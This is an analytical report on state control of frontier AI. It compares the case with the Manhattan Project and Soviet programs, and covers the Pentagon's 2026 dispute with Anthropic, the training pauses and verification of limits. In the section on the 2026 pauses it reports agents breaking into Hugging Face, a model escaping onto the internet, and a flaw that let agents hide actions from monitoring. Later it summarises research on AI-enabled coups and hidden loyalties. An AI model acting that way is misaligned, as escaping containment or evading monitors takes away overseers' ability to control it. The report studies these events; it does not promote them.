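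China's open models partly undercut Guo and Xu's argument, because Chinese laboratories have come close to the American ones with far less computing power. The Carnegie paper says that provinces and companies can adapt a free model instead of training their own, which lowers the cost of spreading AI through a weak economy. It also reports that private investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025, so state enterprises and indebted local governments drove much of the adoption. That supports Guo and Xu's worry about demand.

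The Carnegie paper cites industrial policy research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues showing that Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Many of these invested in inland regions that private investors had neglected. When Beijing published its national AI plan in 2017, it could redirect this existing system toward AI. Local governments competed to attract companies, and the state kept most large Western competitors out of the home market. China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, and Chinese companies came to dominate the facial recognition market.

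But this policy did not produce a Chinese ChatGPT. In 2017 officials thought of AI as a set of applications such as surveillance and speech recognition, and the state bought a great deal of surveillance technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials realized that China had fallen behind and gave companies more room. In April 2023 regulators drafted a rule that would have required all training data to be true and accurate, but they softened it by July after scholars and companies objected.

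The Carnegie paper describes this as a cycle in which China's leadership loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If the pattern holds, Beijing will be most tempted to take command just after private companies have done well without state command. The exception would be a crisis that made the leadership feel both behind and threatened, as Stalin felt in August 1945.

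### When command has worked

State command has worked best under the conditions in this table. Frontier AI meets some of them, mostly when a state wants it for a narrow purpose.

| Condition | Bomb projects | Soviet computing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test can show whether the project has succeeded | Yes | No | Only for a specific task |
| The goal stays the same while the work goes on | Yes | No, IBM kept improving its machines | No, competitors keep improving their models |
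| The state is the main customer and needs few units | Yes | Only for priority projects | Only for military and intelligence uses |
| The state can obtain what is scarce by giving orders | Yes, by building plants for fissile material | Partly, but not good components in quantity | Partly in the United States, but China lacks advanced chips |
| Skilled people stay | Yes, during the crash program | Partly, some researchers left the field | Doubtful, though China can restrict travel |

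In the United States, state command would probably bring the next very large training run forward by about a year, because pooling chips would relieve a shortage. This gain would come only once, since further progress would again depend on new chips, new methods and funding. By then the project would have given up some of the customers, revenue and competition that had supplied these. Nobody has measured how much that loss would slow progress, but the Soviet experience with computers suggests that the effect would grow over time. China would face the same slowdown for a smaller gain, because it has fewer chips to pool.

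A state that wanted one capability for its own use, such as a model that finds flaws in power grid software, would be in a position much closer to that of the bomb projects. Officials could set a test, pay for several approaches and stop when one passed. They would probably still start from a model a company had developed for ordinary customers.

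## What power does the American state have over its AI companies?

American officials who want to use a company's model for government work must buy it or find a law that requires the company to supply it. Congress has passed no AI law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the only owner of fissile material. Officials rely instead on laws written for factories, military suppliers and exports. In 2026 they used or threatened to use several of these laws against one company, Anthropic.

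### What each law can compel

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closest to a direct order. It lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fill it before other customers' orders, much as Groves's AAA rating did for steel. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Officials can also use the Act to finance new production and collect information from industry. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but The Cairo Review argues that the order had already made government scrutiny of private frontier models seem normal.

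It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could make an AI company drop its terms of use. Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale or wants something it does not sell. A company could argue that it does not sell a model without usage limits, and the government could answer that the model is the same and only the contract differs. The Act also no longer allows seizure, because Congress let the president's original 1950 power to requisition property expire in 1953.

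Procurement law lets the government choose its suppliers and exclude some of them. Two statutes allow the defense secretary to label a company a "supply chain risk", meaning its products could expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Other contractors must then keep those products out of the military work that the label covers. The labeled company loses business, but the label does not force it to supply anything.

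The Commerce Department can use export controls to require a license to send technology abroad. Since 2022 it has used them to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to the weights of the most capable unpublished models, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Such a rule can keep a model from foreign customers, but it does not give the government a copy.

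The government has less power to classify information about AI than about atomic energy, where the 1946 law covered even private ideas. Officials can classify information outside atomic energy only if the government owns, produces or controls it, so a laboratory's own AI research normally stays outside the classification system until the laboratory does classified work. A 1951 law lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions, but it operates through patent applications, so a company can avoid it by not filing one.

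Finally, the government can take private property for public use, but the Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation. A president also needs authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Compensation would be very expensive for a company like Anthropic, whose offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is nearly 40 times what the Manhattan Project cost in 2026 dollars, and some of the value would disappear if the staff left.

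### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute between the two sides, who agreed on most of them. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without human control.

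These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the terms. The military already had a working model, so the argument was about who could decide how it was used.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary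 Pete Hegseth instructed his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

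Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. He made the formal determination on March 3 but did not carry out the other threat.

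The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case by legal researchers. It also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another site's article.

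### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. One went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin ruled for Anthropic provisionally on March 26 and finally on August 27. She held that officials had punished the company for criticizing the government, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production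 Act counted against him, because using it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit saw the case differently from the start, and on April 8 three of its judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

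On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion that Claude was a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had enough influence over the model to count as a risk because it had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Hegseth did not have to show that the company meant any harm.

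The two courts applied different statutes. Lin examined why officials had acted, while the majority in Washington examined whether the secretary could reasonably see a danger. Every AI company trains its own models, and most can update them. If that is enough for the secretary to reasonably see a danger, the Pentagon could designate any AI supplier it stopped trusting.

Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It wrote that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The argument for the Pentagon is that an army needs to know its tools will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, Thayer (2026) writes that Lin gave too little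 weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker reason to ban the company from other contractors' work.

On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early December 2026, the rehearing request still appeared to be pending, and the second designation remained in force.

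Michael said on television on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference. He described a disagreement over terms of service and did not suggest that Anthropic might sabotage its model.

The dispute has been expensive for Anthropic but not crippling. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure, and its stock offering in November still set a record. Losing the Pentagon agreement itself hardly mattered, because it was worth at most $50 million per half-year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Lin struck down a ban on all business with defense contractors, which would have been much more serious because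 they include many of the largest American companies.

### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a risk, other officials were seeking closer ties with AI companies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and adapt the best commercial models. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the military that collects signals intelligence, to help with cyber operations against China.

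Trump signed a broader order on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can attack or defend computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize any licensing or permit requirement for new models.

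In China, a company must register a public AI service before launching it. The American order formally leaves a developer free to decline, but the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access and regular consultation before major launches. A company that sells to the government, needs permits for data centers and wants export approvals has good reasons to cooperate.

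The restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, soon tested this arrangement. Anthropic had already judged the model ready for release. According to the company, officials supplied no evidence or details of the suspected way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review names no statute behind the restriction, and infers that the NSA, the Commerce Department and White House officials were probably involved. It says Chinese actors may have gained access to Mythos, but calls this unlikely to have been the main reason for the restriction.

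Amazon Web Services, which reportedly raised the alarm, was well placed to do so because a company that hosts a model can notice misuse that the developer misses. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. That role would be awkward for Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic but also develops its own models. There is no published evidence that commercial rivalry influenced its warning, but a company's competitor could now help decide whether its product stays on sale, and no law sets out what evidence the competitor must provide.

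According to the essay, Washington also faces a drawback, because foreign customers who fear losing access to an American model without warning may choose a Chinese model whose weights they can keep.

### Proposed stakes, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In mid-2026 the discussion extended to ownership. Senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a portion of profits, according to reports cited by the R Street Institute. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The government had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

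Owning a stake in an AI company would not necessarily give the government control of it. Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the votes through their special shares, so a government that owned half of the company's ordinary shares could collect half of the profits and still be outvoted on most decisions.

Trump chose a looser arrangement on September 29, when he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The government cannot enforce the accord in court.

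On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Force's members also include Emil Michael, who was still fighting Anthropic, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has 120 days to produce a report. Clayton's job includes preparing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*.

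The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The law firm Bracewell's analysis, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), describes it as a way to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI and to deal with Clayton's group. Both bodies coordinate existing powers. They own no laboratories or data centers and cannot tell a company what to train, whereas the Soviet First Main Directorate could tell its institutes what to do.

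On November 3, 2026, Americans elected the Congress that sits from January 2027. The election did not change the government's present powers, because they rest on existing statutes and presidential orders. It matters for proposals that need legislation, such as Sanders's stake, Blackburn's bill or any compulsory test before a release.

### Four views of nationalization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would run some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that none should command something so powerful. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, though people often read the essay as a forecast of outright seizure. No such project had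 appeared by December 2026, but his deadline had not yet passed.

People who expect soft nationalization think a single project is unlikely because policymakers value competition, companies worth trillions of dollars would resist, and officials can get the security they want through smaller interventions. The government could put permanent staff inside laboratories, require approval for large training runs or appoint directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The events of 2026 mostly fit this forecast, since Washington sought early access to models and discussed owning shares in the companies but did not take any of them over. The Pentagon dispute fits less well, because Hegseth avoided the limits on Claude's use by excluding Anthropic, which gave up some of the influence that a major customer has.

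Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to confiscate AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argues that a few executives control a technology they themselves say could cause human extinction, and that the public cannot see inside their companies. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty. His proposal differs from France's nationalizations in the 1980s, when the government compensated shareholders.

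Ackerman proposes taking control of AI models through the Defense Production Act, but the Act has not authorized seizure since 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The proposal also conflicts politically with his objection that AI is embedding itself in the security state, because the president would apply the Act, probably through the same security agencies. To put the models under anyone else, Congress would need to create a new public body, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission.

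Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, opposes both full government ownership of AI companies and partial government stakes in them. He thinks competition helps discover which ideas work, and expects officials who co-own AI companies to choose winners for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, since AI systems produce and carry so much of it. He would address the risks through broad taxes and general regulation. Soviet computing, where planners assigned customers to factories, supports his point about innovation. His argument is less helpful when the concern is a dangerous model, because customers may prefer a product whose risks fall on other people. General regulation could cover that case, but the disagreement would then be over how strict the rules should be.

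### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review expects Washington to act in stages and to consider a takeover only if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. The last column compares the stages with events up to December 2026.

| Stage | What the government would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Require reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters | Voluntary testing and early access |
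| Conditional permission | Control some releases, restrict users and limit the publication of weights | One temporary restriction, on Fable 5 |
| Operational integration | Direct computing capacity, run classified development and set up secure sites | Some classified use, with Anthropic engineers at the NSA |
| Hard nationalization | Take ownership | None |

Four developments could push the government further. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in cyberattacks or biological engineering. Mythos is an early case, according to the essay. The second is officials learning of a major advance too late or being unable to evaluate it themselves. The third is military dependence, because commanders who rely on a model will demand guaranteed access and the right to override its maker. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

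The Pentagon dispute suggests that a government is more likely to seize a supplier it cannot replace. Hegseth demanded the right to override Anthropic, but he could walk away when it refused because other companies offered comparable models. Competition among AI companies therefore reduces the pressure for nationalization, which would grow if one company moved far ahead of the rest.

### These powers and those of General Groves

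| Part of control | Groves, 1942–1946 | The US government, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owned the main plants and the bomb material | Companies own the models and most of the computers |
| Custody | Contractors handled the material inside guarded government sites | Companies and cloud providers hold the weights, though agencies can run some models in their own systems |
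| Direction | Groves set the product, the deadline and the budget, and contractors chose many of the methods | Agencies choose what to buy and may demand priority, but companies decide what to train |
| Authority to stop | Groves could close a plant in a day | Officials can end government use, and once restricted a public model under disputed authority |

Unlike Hegseth's government, Groves's could also threaten to seize plants under a 1940 law, though seizure would not have given Groves a working reactor. Hegseth wanted Claude, which already existed. Only a contract kept him from using it for every purpose he named, but he also needed Anthropic to keep improving it.

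The bargaining positions also differed. Anthropic earned nearly all its money from other customers, so the Pentagon could not persuade it with a contract. Groves accepted DuPont's conditions because he wanted that company in particular, whereas Hegseth had other vendors and rejected Anthropic's.

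## Who could stop a dangerous AI project, and who could verify a limit on it?

Hegseth could end the Pentagon's use of Claude, but Anthropic and its competitors went on training new models. No American law clearly lets an official halt that training. A few political leaders can stop a state project, while the decision to stop a private one belongs to executives, who answer to investors and worry that a rival will carry on. Anyone willing to stop also needs a way to check whether the others have stopped.

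### What the builders of the bomb could do

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago questioned using the bomb on Japan. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, objected in a report dated June 11. They expected other countries to build the bomb within a few years, whatever Washington kept secret. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

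Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with Stimson's staff. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read the Franck Report. On June 1, a committee of officials had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Its four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reported on June 16 that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The committee stood by its recommendation.

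Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had signed the Franck Report, then wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed the version of July 17, the day after the Trinity test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through the project's channels, and Groves held it until August 1. Truman was then at a conference in Germany and almost certainly never saw it. Oppenheimer did not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos.

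The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In July the Chicago laboratory's director polled 150 of them. Fifteen percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective, and 46 percent favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Most of the others wanted a demonstration elsewhere.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had no serious bomb program. Unlike Kapitsa, he did not need a dictator's permission to leave. But security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. His departure did not delay the project.

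Secrecy rules kept these scientists from going to Congress or the newspapers, so they could appeal only to the officials whose plan they opposed. By then they had also finished most of the work that only they could do. A mass refusal in 1943 might have delayed the bomb, but most of them feared at the time that Germany would build one first.

Staff at AI companies can quit and say why in public. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's interest in slowing down that September to resignations and to warnings from former researchers. The company had also just disclosed serious security failures, so it is hard to tell how much the resignations mattered.

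### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most advanced models several times.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Rapid progress, the cyber abilities of its Astra model and the Hugging Face break-in |
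| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model had used a configuration error to get onto the internet |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for research into more capable ones | 14 days after training | To keep AI from improving itself without human control |

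OpenAI spent the September pause having teams of agents try to break out of its own restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The August details come from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), and the length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

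Outsiders could check only part of this. Two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

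Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay on November 30. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models, which Amodei said had caused "costly delays".

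No official ordered any of these pauses, and probably none could have. The Defense Production Act makes companies supply things, and the restriction on Fable 5 applied to a finished model. OpenAI's board could have overruled Sam Altman, its chief executive. Anthropic's board could have overruled Amodei, but the founders and employees can apparently outvote the trust that elects most of the board.

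Investors did not prevent the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because the stock was joining a widely followed group of share indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The post also questions the delay itself, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

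The same blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic moved something. The company's share prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Securities law thus gave outsiders a partial check that no AI law provided, but that check would disappear if the state took over the company.

A short delay costs Anthropic less than a full stop would. On average, about $8 billion of its computing commitments fall due every six weeks in the year to September 2027, but it can still use those machines to serve customers and do other research. The pauses show that executives will accept delays of weeks, but are little evidence of whether they would accept a delay of years.

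### The proposals of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei first argued for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally, and submit to tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would work inside each laboratory. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

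Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei does not explain how he would know this. The gap is serious because only Anthropic can enforce the promise. Amodei himself concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

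Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of control if people could no longer understand it. They also write that the September pause was a real competitive setback, and that a laboratory that slows down on its own cannot know whether the others are slowing down too.

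OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei would put them in law. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman do not name anyone to verify the limits or say what would happen to a company that broke them. Such an agreement would be hardest to keep when it mattered most, because the company furthest ahead would have the most to gain by leaving. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also raise antitrust questions.

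### One state project or several companies?

Some people think the government should merge rival AI projects into one. They argue that a single project would have no domestic competitor to fear, so it could use its lead to work on safety, and that soldiers and intelligence officers could protect its weights better than a company could. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, written for the research group Forethought, Hadshar, Davidson and MacAskill (2024) found the effects on racing and security uncertain. They leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

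The claim about racing is correct but incomplete. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A merged project would not have to race other American companies, and pooling chips might extend its lead over Chinese models by about a year. But its leaders would have to choose to use the extra time for safety, and a government that created the project out of fear of China would be tempted to go faster instead. Groves did not slow the Manhattan Project when intelligence showed that Germany had no bomb.

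It is harder to judge whether a single project would be more secure than several companies. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign service has a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights from any one of five companies, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so a single project with a 40 percent chance of theft would look much safer. But spies would put all their effort into that project, and a theft would yield the combined work of the whole industry. The Manhattan Project had guarded towns and strict secrecy, and Soviet spies still got the design of its plutonium bomb.

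The strongest objection is that the project's leaders could use it to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators now depend on people such as soldiers, officials and workers, whom advanced AI could replace. They describe several ways this could help a small group seize power. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them instead of to the law, someone could build hidden loyalties into widely used models, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

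The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 supports the claim about dependence. Hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient AI systems would not have refused. The idea that AI could replace a whole security force is a forecast, though, and OpenAI's trouble with its own agents suggests that a plotter might not be able to rely on them either.

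Separate companies may not check power well at present. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but other companies accepted them, so the military still got its models. The refusal did bring the dispute before courts and newspapers, which would not have happened with a secret project. The head of a company far ahead of its rivals could install hidden loyalties in its models too. Private ownership lowers the risk only while several companies have comparable models and a government can police them.

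In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption usually behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival facing defeat has reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. They also argue that the race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and that the winner would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy.

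They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. For example, each government might value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint has an expected value of 4*p* and racing has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one-half. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would have an expected value of 4*p* + 1 and would always be better, however much the governments trusted each other.

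Much therefore depends on whether leaders fear winning such a race. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why they should, but the leaders may disagree. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, and it is disputed whether Beijing is pursuing superintelligence at all. Stalin's crash program after Hiroshima is better evidence for Katzke and Futerman's point about rivals.

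### A project inside an authoritarian state

Chinese AI companies have less room to refuse military demands than American ones. None is known to have fought the army in public as Anthropic fought the Pentagon, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to help a company that did. They can still decline a tender, send their second-best people or put commercial work first. Engineers can move to a competitor, and published models let foreigners see roughly what a company can do.

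If a ministry took over the AI firms, no organization would be left that could refuse, although individuals could still work slowly or badly. A consortium would leave its partners some room to delay, and a government that steered separate firms would leave them the most.

The leaders of such a project would also find it harder to learn the truth about it. Stalin's bomb was easier to verify because an explosion is hard to fake. Even so, the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Beria asked a Soviet scientist who had watched an American test whether the Soviet one looked the same. Beria could also check what his physicists told him against spies' reports.

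Leaders without such checks have believed badly wrong figures. In 1958, when competition to meet Mao's targets was at its height, Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tons. The government later revised this to about 200 million. The state demanded grain on the basis of the false reports, which helped cause a famine. Grain can be weighed, but it is much harder to establish whether a model would obey in a crisis or is hiding something from its testers, and the managers of a secret project would have reasons to give a reassuring answer.

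A careful dictator could set up a second team to test the first one's work, much as Beria received reports from both the makers and the users of bomb parts. It would help if the second team could report bad news without punishment. OpenAI found flaws in its systems by attacking them, but METR and Redwood, whose staff did not depend on OpenAI for their careers, found more.

Secret projects can also deceive the rest of the world. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a large weapons program behind Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines. Western governments learned the program's scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed a Biopreparat institute and defected on a trip to France in 1989. Whatever their purpose, China's travel limits on AI staff make such a defection less likely.

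### Counting plutonium, chips and weights

Inspectors check nuclear plants by bookkeeping. They add the material that entered a plant to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they find:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The first Soviet plant got about 100 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium, so it had to process 80 tons of metal to get that much, which took an industrial plant. But plutonium can't be measured exactly. If a large modern plant separates 8 tons a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras.

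| Question for an inspector | Fissile material | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count it? | Yes, by weight, with some error | Yes, roughly, through a few chipmakers and visible data centers | No, since one copy can become many |
| Does it show what someone did with it? | Often, because reactors and enrichment plants leave physical traces | No, the same chip can rank advertisements or train a model | Partly, if the owner lets others test the model |
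| Can the owner hide it? | With difficulty | Small amounts easily, very large sites with difficulty | Easily |

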